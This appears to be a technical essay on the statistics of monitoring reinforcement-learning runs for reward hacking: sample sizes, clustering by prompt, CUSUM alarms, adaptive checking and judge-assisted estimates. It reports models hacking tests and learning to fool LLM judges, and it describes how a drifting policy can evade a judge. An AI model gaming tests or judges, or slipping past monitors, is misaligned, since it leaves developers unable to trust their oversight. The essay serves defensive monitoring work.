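If 1% of outputs are hacks, 300 checks have a 95.3% chance of finding at least one in a batch of 10,000 outputs and a 95.1% chance in a batch of a million, even though the sampling rate drops from 3% to 0.03%. Keeping the sampling rate at 3% gives much less consistent results. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, it amounts to 30 checks, which have only a 26% chance of finding a hack.

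Financial auditors follow the same principle. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, says in its standard on audit sampling that population size has a "negligible" effect on sample size for large populations.

Batch size matters when the checks cover much of the batch. If a batch of 500 outputs contains five hacks, 300 checks find at least one 99% of the time. But this gain applies only to questions about that batch. Developers usually want to know how often the policy produces hacks, and the batch is just a sample of the policy's possible outputs. Even if they checked all 256 programs from one step and found no hacks, the policy's hack rate could be as high as 1.2%, assuming the programs were independent.

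### Showing that the rate has risen

If no hack is acceptable, finding one is enough to raise the alarm. If some hacks are tolerable, finding only one may suggest that the rate is acceptably low. In one of Kaur's comparisons, exactly one harmful answer in 520 is nearly seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, since about five would be typical at 1%.

Suppose the developers set the safe limit τ at 2% and want to know whether the hack rate has risen to 5%. At a 5% rate, 59 checks give them a 95% chance of finding at least one hack. But if the rate were still 2%, 59 checks would find at least one hack 70% of the time. The developers therefore have to count the hacks and conclude that the rate has risen only if they find more hacks than a 2% rate would plausibly produce.

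They must choose two error probabilities. The *significance level* is the chance of a false alarm when the rate is at the limit, here 5%. The *power* is the chance of an alarm when the rate has reached the level that worries them, here 80%. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, then needs roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

checks, where p₀ is the safe limit and p₁ the higher rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard normal curve that have 95% and 80% of the area below them. The formula comes from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 0.230 + 0.183 = 0.414 and the bottom is 0.03, which gives 191 checks.

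The number rises steeply as the increase gets smaller:

| True hack rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a hack | Checks for an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 1,398 |
| 5% | 59 | 191 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |

The normal approximation gives slightly too few checks here. With 191 checks, the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% is eight hacks. At that threshold, the exact binomial false-alarm rate is 4% and the power is 74%. NIST suggests adding 1/(p₁ − p₀) checks as a correction, which raises the total to 224. With an alarm at nine hacks, the power is then 79%.

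The calculation also treats the 2% as a known limit. If the developers instead want to show that the rate has risen since an earlier batch, they have to estimate both rates, which takes about 460 checks in each batch by the same approximation. Detecting a change in rarer events takes many more checks. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models compared.

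When the proxy and the gold score are both continuous, each check gives the size of the gap between them instead of a pass or fail. Let σ be the standard deviation of this gap from one output to the next, and δ the increase in the average gap that the developers want to detect. With the same significance level and power, and a known starting average, the number of checks is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 6.2(σ/δ)².

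This is the one-sided version of a standard formula in *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a set of notes from Chalmers University in Sweden. If scores run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, detecting an increase of 0.1 takes about 25 checks, 0.05 takes about 100, and 0.02 takes about 620.

An average works well for detecting drift that affects most outputs a little, but poorly for detecting rare, severe hacks. Suppose 2% of outputs become hacks and the gap for each grows by 0.5. The average gap grows by only 0.01, so the formula gives about 2,500 checks. If the verifier can recognise a hack, 149 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers with a continuous gold score can therefore benefit from counting large gaps as well as averaging all gaps.

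### When outputs share a prompt

All of these figures depend on the checks being independent, but training methods such as GRPO produce many outputs for the same prompt. If the quick tests for one task have a gap, several of its 16 programs may exploit it, while another task's tests may have no gap to exploit. Checking a second program from the first task therefore adds less information than checking one from a new task.

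The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 when the prompt makes no difference and 1 when all outputs for a prompt get the same verdict. If the overall hack rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5, finding one hack raises the chance that another output for the same prompt is a hack to 52.5%.

Suppose the developers check m outputs for each prompt they sample, and let v be the variance of a single verdict. The number of hacks among the m outputs has a variance made up of m separate variances, which add up to mv, and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv each. The total is

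mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the outputs were independent, the result would be mv. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Developers need to multiply the number of checks by this factor to get the same precision as they would with independent outputs.

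With 16 outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. If the developers check every output for each prompt they sample, testing for a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 1,620 checks, spread over roughly 102 prompts. If they check one output per prompt, it takes only 191 checks, but they need 191 prompts. In the running example, a step might consist of 16 tasks with 16 programs each. Checking all 256 programs would give about as much information on the policy's overall hack rate as 30 independent checks, while checking one program from each of 13 tasks would give about as much as 13 independent checks.

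Checking more outputs from the same prompt soon adds little. If the correlation between those outputs is ρ, then m of them are worth m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent checks, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, one prompt is worth at most two independent checks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even a modest correlation can greatly reduce the number of independent checks when each prompt has many outputs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 20 outputs per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 outputs were worth 407 independent ones.

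Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation directly for code in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompts, and scored the programs with the problem site's own tests. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. These figures are for passing the tests, not for hacking. The models also ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike, so correlations during training could be lower.

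Other evidence suggests that hacks do cluster by task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and judges classed between 16.3% and 82.5% of the solutions as hacks, depending on the type of task. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, OpenAI's o3 model hacked one task in all ten runs. Lyu and colleagues trained a model in 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. Hacking took hold in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates how hacking spreads during training and allows each prompt its own hack probability. The paper's coding runs used 16 to 64 outputs per prompt, and at ρ = 0.5 a group of 64 would have a design effect of 32.5.

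Clustering also makes clean samples less reassuring. In the extreme case, 5% of prompts produce only hacks and the rest produce none. Checking one output from each of 59 prompts then has a 95% chance of finding a hack, while checking all 16 outputs from each of four prompts takes 64 checks and has only a 19% chance. The design effect describes variance, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one hack. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own hack rate, is a better guide. Under this model, with an average rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, a 95% chance takes about 288 checks in groups of 16, whereas multiplying 59 by the design effect of 8.5 gives about 500.

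Published results can hide this problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts, not responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produced a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

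One check per prompt isn't always cheapest. A person who reviews code may need 20 minutes to understand a new task and only five minutes for each program. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeated runs per problem when each problem has its own cost, and the same calculation applies here. If starting on a prompt costs c_p and checking each output costs c_o, the best number of outputs per prompt is about

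√[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_p/c_o)].

At ρ = 0.5, the reviewer should check two programs per task. If every task already has an automatic test suite, c_p is close to zero and the developers should spread their checks as widely as they can.

Using the same prompts before and after a stretch of training can also help, because differences in prompt difficulty then partly cancel out. *Who Gets Named* used this approach to compare models. But a fixed set of prompts can miss hacks that develop on other prompts, so it can't fully replace a fresh random sample.

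### The problem of repeated looks

A significance level of 5% applies to a single test, but developers who monitor a training run will want to test repeatedly. If the hack rate stays at the safe limit, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. For twenty independent tests, the chance of no alarm is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. At 13 checks per step, a batch of 191 checks takes 15 steps. A run of 400 steps has room for 26 batches, which raises the chance of a false alarm to 74%.

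Adding each new batch to the old ones and testing the total reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of a false positive when doctors repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as results accumulate. With each test at the 5% significance level, the chance is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. These figures are lower than for independent tests because successive tests share much of their data, but the chance still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

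Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter test at each look. For ten looks, a significance level of about 1% per look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, and for twenty looks the level is 0.75%. Investigators must fix the number of looks in advance, and the method suits a treatment difference that stays constant throughout the trial, whereas drift can begin partway through a training run. If the hack rate is 2% for nineteen batches and 5% in the twentieth, the average over all the checks is only 2.15%.

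Testing each new batch separately avoids this dilution, but each test then needs a stricter significance level, which makes every batch larger. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across twenty independent tests, each test needs a level of about 0.26%. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% with 80% power then takes about 368 checks per batch instead of 191. In the running example, 368 checks take 29 training steps. Hacks can spread faster than that, as the planted words did in one of the CHERRL runs. Monitoring a changing policy therefore calls for a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every check and can raise an alarm before a batch is full.

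## How the sampling rate sets the delay before an alarm

With a sequential test, a large rise in the hack rate can set off the alarm within a few checks, while a small rise takes hundreds. The sampling rate determines how many outputs the system produces in the meantime.

### Adding up the evidence

The evidence from one check is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its verdict at the higher hack rate divided by its probability at the safe limit. With a safe limit of 2% and a higher rate of 5%, as in the batch tests above, a hack has a ratio of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 and a clean verdict has a ratio of 0.95/0.98 = 0.969. The ratios of independent checks multiply, so the test adds their logarithms to a running total. Each hack adds 0.916 and each clean verdict subtracts 0.031, so one hack outweighs 29 clean verdicts.

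If the hack rate stays at the limit, the total falls by an average of 0.012 per check. If the rate is 5%, the total rises by an average of 0.0163 per check. This second figure is the KL divergence between the new rate r and the safe limit τ:

h = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), bases its account of the main methods on this change of direction. After 1,000 checks at the limit, however, a simple running total stands at about −12, and evidence of drift has to make up that deficit before it can count towards an alarm.

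In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this with the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero. If L is the likelihood ratio of the latest check, the rule is

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log L_n), starting from W_0 = 0.

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, log A. A single hack takes W from 0 to 0.92, and 30 clean verdicts in a row bring it back to 0. With A = 1,000 the threshold is 6.91, which W reaches after eight hacks with few clean verdicts between them, or after more hacks spread over a longer stretch.

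These weights are suited to detecting a rise to 5%. W climbs steadily only if hacks make up more than about 3.3% of the checked outputs, so a rate of 3% is over the limit but would set off this alarm only if the checked outputs happened to include unusually many hacks. Developers who want to detect smaller rises need weights chosen for them.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a series of normally distributed measurements. After the first 500, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 measurements later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

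### Alarms that stay valid at every look

If the false-alarm scale is A, a CUSUM with threshold log A runs for at least A checks on average before a false alarm, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*.

Each check can be treated as a bet that takes a stake of one unit and returns 2.5 units if the output is a hack and 0.969 if it is clean. The average payoff is exactly 1 at a hack rate of 2%, and less at any lower rate. Statisticians call a payoff an *e-value* if it is never negative and averages at most 1 while the system is safe. If the system is safe, a gambler who starts with one unit and stakes everything on every check has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. This is true however often they look at the balance, so this kind of test avoids the inflated false-positive rates that Pocock calculated for repeated tests. The hack rate can also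 vary from check to check, provided that the chance of a hack, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 2%.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses a CUSUM in this form, with the recursion

U_n = L_n × max(1, U_{n−1})

and an alarm at A. The gambler starts afresh with one unit whenever the balance has dropped below one. Since max(1, U) is never more than 1 + U, the expected balance of a safe system grows by at most one unit per check, so it takes at least A checks on average to reach A. A second guarantee follows from the same fact: the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks is at most m/A.

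By that standard, A = 1,000 is lenient. A run of 400 steps with 256 outputs each and b = 1% includes about 1,024 checks, so m/A is above 1 and guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of a false alarm during the whole run below 5%, the developers need A to be about 20,500. The threshold is the logarithm of A, so it rises only from 6.9 to 9.9, and detecting drift takes less than 50% more checks.

A related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, replaces max(1, U) with 1 + U. It gives the same guarantees but performs badly when most outputs go unchecked, because it adds 1 for every output, checked or not. Cao simulated 500 safe streams of 205,000 outputs with A = 10,000 and sampling rates of 1% or less. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raised a false alarm in every stream, while the CUSUM did so in at most three.

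Checking several programs for the same task can break these guarantees, because hacks cluster by task. After one check finds a hack, the next bet on that task can have an average payoff well above 1 even when the overall hack rate is within the limit. Developers can avoid this by checking one program per task or by combining all the verdicts on a task into a single bet.

### From checks to training steps

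In 1971, Gary Lorden studied these tests and measured their worst-case delay. His criterion assumes the onset time and earlier record of checks that make the delay longest, then averages over what happens afterwards. For a CUSUM applied to every output, the worst record is one that leaves W at zero. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder criterion that keeps the worst onset time but averages over the earlier records. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Lorden's criterion fits an opponent who sees the observations and decides when the change begins, while Pollak's fits one who knows only how the test performs. Lorden's is the more cautious choice for training, because verdicts can influence the policy and so when it drifts.

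After onset the evidence grows by an average of h per check, so the alarm needs about log A/h checks. As A grows, no other test with the same false-alarm rate can do better than this by more than a vanishing fraction. If developers check a random share b of outputs, each output contributes b × h on average, and the delay is about

log A/(b·h) outputs.

For a rise from 2% to 5%, h is 0.0163. With A = 1,000, the alarm takes ln(1,000)/0.0163, or about 424 checks. At a sampling rate of b = 1%, it takes about 42,400 outputs to reach that many checks, which is 166 training steps of 256 programs each.

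| New hack rate | h | Checks | Steps at b = 1% | Steps at b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 3,118 | 1,218 | 244 |
| 5% | 0.0163 | 424 | 166 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 82 | 32 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 23 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 5 or 6 | 2 | under 1 |

The sampling rate matters most while drift is small. Raising the sampling rate from 1% to 5% shortens the delay by 133 steps if the hack rate has risen to 5%, but by less than two steps if the hack rate has risen to 50%. For small rises, h is roughly proportional to the square of the hack rate's excess over the limit, so halving the excess multiplies the delay by about four.

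The table assumes that the test's weights match the new rate, which developers won't know in advance. The CUSUM with weights for 5% needs about 16 checks to detect a rate of 50%, rather than the five or six needed with matching weights. Developers can instead run several CUSUMs with weights for different rates and raise the alarm when their average balance reaches A. With eight CUSUMs, this raises the threshold for the best-fitting one by at most log 8, or 2.1. Detecting a 50% rate then takes about seven checks, and detecting a 5% rate takes about 550.

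The table also assumes a sudden jump, but in practice hacks spread over many steps, as in the CHERRL runs. Suppose the hack rate rises from 2% by half a percentage point per step, and the test always uses the best weights for the current hack rate. The alarm comes after about 30 steps at b = 1%, when 17% of programs are hacks, and after about 16 steps at b = 5%, when 10% are. Five times as many checks cut the delay by a little less than half, because the first few steps of drift provide hardly any evidence at either sampling rate.

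### Checking more after a bad result

With a fixed sampling rate, the share of outputs checked is the same after 50 clean checks as it is just after a hack. Harold Dodge, one of the inventors of acceptance sampling, published a more flexible plan for continuous production in 1943. Inspectors examine every item until a set number, i, pass in a row. They then examine only a fraction f of items, chosen at random. As soon as they find a defective item, they go back to examining every item.

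If p is the defect rate, the plan inspects a long-run share of

f/[f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

of all items. With i = 50 and f = 1%, the share is 1.3% at a defect rate of 0.5%, 2.7% at 2%, 12% at 5%, and over 99% at 20%. Dodge's plan was a way to limit the number of defective items that reach customers, but its checks can also feed a CUSUM. The e-value guarantee still holds, because the decision to check an output depends only on earlier verdicts. In the running example, a hack rate of 5% would then set off the alarm after about 14 steps. Random checks at 2.7%, which cost the same while the rate is at the limit, would take about 61.

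Later work designs the checking rule and the alarm together. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, assume a small, constant chance that the change begins at each observation. Their method, DE-Shiryaev, tracks the probability that the change has already begun and compares it with two thresholds. It skips observations while the probability is below the lower threshold, and the probability rises with time. It takes every observation between the two thresholds and raises the alarm above the upper one. In simulations where the average of normal measurements jumped by one standard deviation, the method skipped up to 70% of observations before the change, and its delay was within 10% of the delay of a test that took every observation. It also clearly outperformed a test that skipped the same share at random.

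In theory, the delay of DE-Shiryaev approaches that of full observation as false alarms become rarer, but at low sampling rates the two can remain far apart until false alarms are extremely rare. In one simulation that used only 7.5% of the observations before the change, the average delay was 30, while the full-observation formula gave 13. The two values came within about 10% of each other only when the probability of a false alarm was around 10⁻²².

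Few developers could say how likely drift is to begin at each output. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) presents DE-CuSum, a method that doesn't need this probability. It lets the CUSUM total fall below zero, then skips observations, adding a fixed amount μ to the total for each one skipped, until the total returns to zero. The stronger the latest evidence against drift, the more observations it skips. Before a change from a rate τ to a rate r, it takes roughly a share μ/(μ + k) of the observations, where k is the KL divergence from τ to r, not from r to τ.

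In the running example k is 0.012, so a 1% sampling rate needs μ of about 0.00012. When the total is zero, a clean verdict lowers it to −0.031, and the system then skips 254 programs, about one training step. When a check finds a hack, the total jumps to 0.92 and the system checks every program until the total drops below zero again. After the hack rate rises to 5%, one check in twenty starts such a burst, and about 60% of bursts continue until the alarm. The average delay is about 35 steps, compared with 166 for random checks at the same sampling rate.

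Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the delay of DE-CuSum exceeds that of a CUSUM with full observation by at most a constant, however high the alarm threshold, though the constant can be large. In their simulations, taking half of the observations before the change added little delay, but taking a quarter added a delay of about six observations. The breaks also need a maximum length. Without one, a single measurement that strongly suggests no change could cause a break of any length and make Lorden's worst-case delay infinite. Pass-or-fail verdicts limit the breaks automatically, because a clean verdict can lower the total by only 0.031.

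All these savings come before the change. Afterwards the system checks nearly everything, and the 424 checks fall within about two training steps. An automatic test suite on spare machines can easily handle that many checks in that time, but a small team of human reviewers would find it hard.

A system can run a weaker test, which uses fewer resources, on outputs it would otherwise skip. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) combines a weaker and a stronger test in one CUSUM. The system starts with the stronger test, which is more informative. When the total falls below zero, the system multiplies the shortfall by a chosen factor, and the result becomes a new floor for the total. It then uses the weaker test until the total rises above zero or that test has run a set number of times. Then it resets the total to zero and returns to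 the stronger test, the only one that can raise the alarm. The multiplier and the maximum number of weaker tests determine how often the system uses the stronger one. The delay is at most a constant longer than if the system used the stronger test every time.

Lubenia and Banerjee assume that each test can detect the change and that the distributions of its results before and after the change are known. The three quick tests in the running example can't detect the change, because hacks pass them by definition. A language-model judge could serve as the cheap test, but training can change its error rate. The maximum on cheap tests limits the damage, because the full suite still runs regularly even if the judge misses the change.

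### The wait for the next check

Between two checks a rule that relies on past verdicts learns nothing new. If it checks every hundredth output and the hack rate rises just after a check, the next 99 outputs pass before it has any chance of noticing. Cao proves that no rule of this kind can avoid such a wait, however cleverly it uses its earlier results. If it checks a share b of outputs while the system is safe, its worst-case delay is at least about

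log A/h + 1/b outputs.

The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, and the second is the wait for the first check after onset. They add up because they cover separate periods. Until that check, the rule's verdicts are the same as they would be in a safe system. From then on, even a rule that checks everything gains at most h of evidence per output on average. Cao's proof compares the drifting system with an imaginary safe one whose inputs change in the same way but whose error rate stays at the limit. A rule that sounded the alarm much sooner in the drifting system would also raise too many false alarms in the safe one.

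The average gap between checks is 1/b, and Lorden's criterion puts the onset at the start of a gap. An onset at a random time would fall, on average, halfway through a gap, so the wait for the next check would be about half as long.

For a rise from 2% to 5% with b = 1% and A = 1,000, the expression gives 424 + 100 = 524 outputs, or about two training steps. Random checks take 166 steps because they continue at 1% after the onset. The bound limits checking only while the system is safe, so a rule can check everything once there are grounds for suspicion. The two-step figure is only illustrative, because the bound is asymptotic and its correction terms matter at ordinary values. Cao also proves this general form only for A of at least 1/b⁵, which is ten billion at b = 1%.

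Nobody knows whether any rule attains the bound. Its second term covers only the wait for the first check, and after a rise to 5% that check is clean 95% of the time. A rule like DE-CuSum then goes back to skipping, so dozens of gaps may pass before it detects any sign of the rise. In Cao's simulations, the best rules of this kind had delays 33/b to 39/b longer than full checking.

The result also depends on how false alarms are limited. Requiring a minimum average time to a false alarm is not enough, as Cao shows with a perverse rule that draws a random number before monitoring starts. With probability 1 − b, the rule checks nothing and sounds the alarm at the first output. With probability b, it checks every output and uses a threshold high enough to keep the overall average time to a false alarm at A or more. On average it checks a share b of outputs, and any run that continues past the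 first output has no wait between checks. But at b = 1%, it gives a false alarm at the first output 99% of the time. The result therefore requires a limit on the probability of an early false alarm, such as the m/A guarantee of the CUSUM.

### Letting the inputs trigger checks

A monitor can often observe every input without using any checks, and a change in the inputs may mean that errors have increased. Cao's input-triggered rule divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input of each block with the average from a period known to be safe. If they differ by more than a threshold, the rule checks every output in the next block. The threshold is set so that safe data exceed it with probability b, so the rule checks about the intended share of outputs, b, while nothing has changed.

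The inputs determine only when to check, and the alarm depends entirely on verdicts because a change in the inputs may be harmless. For a sudden, fixed shift in normally distributed inputs, Cao proves that this rule has a delay of about log A/h, so it shortens the delay by at least 1/b outputs, up to small corrections.

In a synthetic test with A set at ten million, the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, against a limit of 10%. As the sampling rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the delay of the input-triggered rule stayed between about 1,300 and 1,400 outputs, while the delay of the fastest of 12 rules based on past verdicts rose from 4,692 to 20,601.

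Cao then used the 2018 American Community Survey to train one model to predict people's income and another to predict travel time. Both models were trained on Californian data and then given data from other places. The income model's error rate was 17.1% in California and 27.8% in South Dakota, and the limit was 20.1%. The average delays below are for a switch to South Dakota with A at one million. Each comes from 500 runs, and a run without an alarm within 200,000 outputs counts as 200,000.

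| Sampling rate before the change | Random checks | Checks guided by past verdicts | Checks triggered by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,920 | 4,260 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | 155,557 | 6,800 | 1,225 |
| 0.2% | 195,950 | 16,706 | 1,293 |

Checking every output gave a delay of 878. For random checks at 1%, the formula log A/(b·h) gives about 82,000, very close to the measured delay. At 0.2%, random checks missed the change in 460 of the 500 runs, so the true average delay is well above the figure in the table. Across both models and all six harmful moves, the input-triggered rule was 3.4 to 19.5 times faster than the best of three further rules based on past verdicts, even though Cao picked the best one after seeing the results.

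The input-triggered rule loses its advantage when the error rate rises but the inputs stay the same. To test this, Cao kept the Californian inputs and reversed 15% of the verdicts at random, which raised the income model's error rate to 27%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the input-triggered rule missed the change in 458 of 500 runs with the income model and in all 500 with the travel-time model. Rules based on past verdicts missed it in no runs with the income model and two with the travel-time model. Theory predicts this weakness, because the lower bound applies to every rule when the inputs don't change, including rules that monitor the inputs.

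Cao's hybrid splits the checking budget equally between the input trigger and a rule based on past verdicts, and checks an output when either selects it. After harmful moves to other states, it was almost as fast as the input trigger alone. When inputs did not change and the total checking rate was 0.5%, it took 16,151 outputs to raise an alarm, about 1.9 times as many as a rule that used the whole budget for checks based on past verdicts.

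Rounding also made small rises hard to detect. Cao had rounded the weights in the main rule based on past verdicts, so the rule's running total climbed steadily only at error rates above 21.9%. With unchanged inputs and an error rate of 21.0%, just above the limit, the rule missed the change in 472 of 500 runs of a million outputs. A version with better rounding and no cap on the total detected the change every time, after an average of about 103,500 outputs.

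Harmless changes have the opposite effect on the input trigger, making it check outputs unnecessarily. The inputs from Washington, DC differed from California's about as much as South Dakota's did, but the income model's error rate there fell to 14.9%. The trigger still checked more than 99.7% of outputs, whatever its nominal rate. The hybrid had the same problem with the travel-time model in Alaska. Cao also tested, on the income model only, a version that adopts the new inputs as its reference once the verdicts show that the error rate is below the limit. In Washington, at a nominal rate of 1%, it checked 2.2% of outputs and raised no false alarms in 500 runs.

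Both weaknesses matter for monitoring a training run. The prompts usually come from the same pool throughout, so a trigger based on them would not fire as the policy learned to hack. Training constantly changes the programs by design, so a trigger based on their general features could end up checking nearly all of them. A trigger based on the programs would need features that change when hacks spread but not when the programs simply improve.

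## Combining a few checks with many cheap predictions

A judge's average score over all outputs can be far from the true hack rate, while a small random sample of checks is unbiased but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined the two. The method averages the judge's scores over all outputs, then adds the judge's average error on the checked ones:

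estimate = (average of f over all outputs) + (average of y − f over checked outputs).

Here y is 1 if the output is a hack and 0 if it isn't, and f is the judge's score for the same output. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 programs. The developers check 500 of them at random and find 30 hacks (6%), while the judge flags 45 of the same 500 (9%). The average of y − f is −3 percentage points, so the estimate is 8 − 3 = 5%. The checks alone would have given 6%, but the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all 10,000 programs, and the formula corrects for this.

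The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is. The judge's scores, f, have the same expected average in a random sample as over all outputs, so the two averages of f cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected average of y, which is the true hack rate. For example, if a useless judge flags every program, f is always 1 and the formula reduces to the share of hacks among the checked programs.

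This argument holds only if the developers fixed the judge beforehand. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) states the condition that the predictor must be chosen without reference to either sample. If developers tune a judge on some checked outputs and then measure its error on those same outputs, the error will look too small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

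### How much a good judge saves

The original formula relies fully on the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ:

estimate = (average of y over checks) + λ × (average of f over all outputs − average of f over checks).

With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, because the bracketed term has an expected value of zero.

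If most outputs are unchecked, the judge's average over all outputs is almost exact, so nearly all the random error comes from y − λf on the n checked ones. Let σ_y and σ_f be the standard deviations of y and f, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n.

The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ_y/σ_f, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_y²/n. Random checks without a judge have a variance of σ_y²/n, so using the judge reduces the variance by a fraction ρ².

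If the predictions have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with the check results, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, so 36 checks give the same precision as 100 checks without predictions. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) calls 100 the *effective sample size* of the 36 checks. The saving is slightly smaller if the checks cover a noticeable share b of the outputs, because the remaining variance is then 1 − ρ²(1 − b), or 39% at b = 5%.

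A judge has to be accurate to reach a correlation of 0.8. If 5% of programs are hacks, a judge that catches 81% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other programs reaches that level.

### When the policy learns to please the judge

Suppose the policy learns during training to write hacks that are harder for the judge to detect. The judge now catches only 20% of hacks and still wrongly flags 1% of other programs. With the hack rate still at 5%, the correlation between the judge's flags and the check results drops to 0.3. Even with the best weight on the judge's predictions, 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the variance remains, so 36 checks give only as much precision as about 40 checks without the judge.

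The judge's average alone would be a poor warning of drift. If the hack rate also rose from 5% to 20%, this judge would flag 4.8% of programs, slightly fewer than the 5% it flagged before training. The corrected estimate would still centre on 20%, because the checks would show an average error of about 15 percentage points.

If the weight is outdated, using the judge can take more checks than ignoring it to reach the same precision. The table shows how many checks used with the judge are as precise as 100 plain random checks, when y and f have equal standard deviations and most outputs are unchecked.

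| Correlation | Checks needed with the best weight | Checks needed with the weight still at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 116 |
| 0 | 100 | 164 |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore estimate the best weight from the data, and they describe the result as essentially never worse than ignoring the judge, which holds for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines small samples, assuming normally distributed scores, and shows that estimating the weight adds error. If the correlation is zero, the estimate that uses the judge is always worse than the one based on checks alone. At any other correlation, using the judge helps only above some minimum number of checks. A developer with 13 checks per step would do better to pool several steps before setting a weight.

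Experiments confirm that optimisation can break the correlation between a judge's scores and the truth. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 models trained on school mathematics problems raised a judge's pass rate while their accuracy stayed flat. The errors carried over to judges from other model families, so replacing the judge may not restore the correlation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a prompt optimiser found which keywords raised the judge's scores and wrapped every answer's explanation in boilerplate full of them.

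### Checking some outputs more than others

So far, every output has had the same chance of being checked. *Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and checks a set number of randomly chosen outputs from each. If group h contains a share W_h of all outputs, the estimated overall hack rate is the sum of W_h times the hack rate found in each group. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W_h²σ_h²/n_h, where σ_h is the standard deviation of verdicts within group h and n_h is the number of checks there.

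An extra check in group h lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². The best plan makes this reduction equal in every group, so n_h must be proportional to W_hσ_h. This rule, called *Neyman allocation*, gives more checks to groups that are large or whose verdicts vary a lot.

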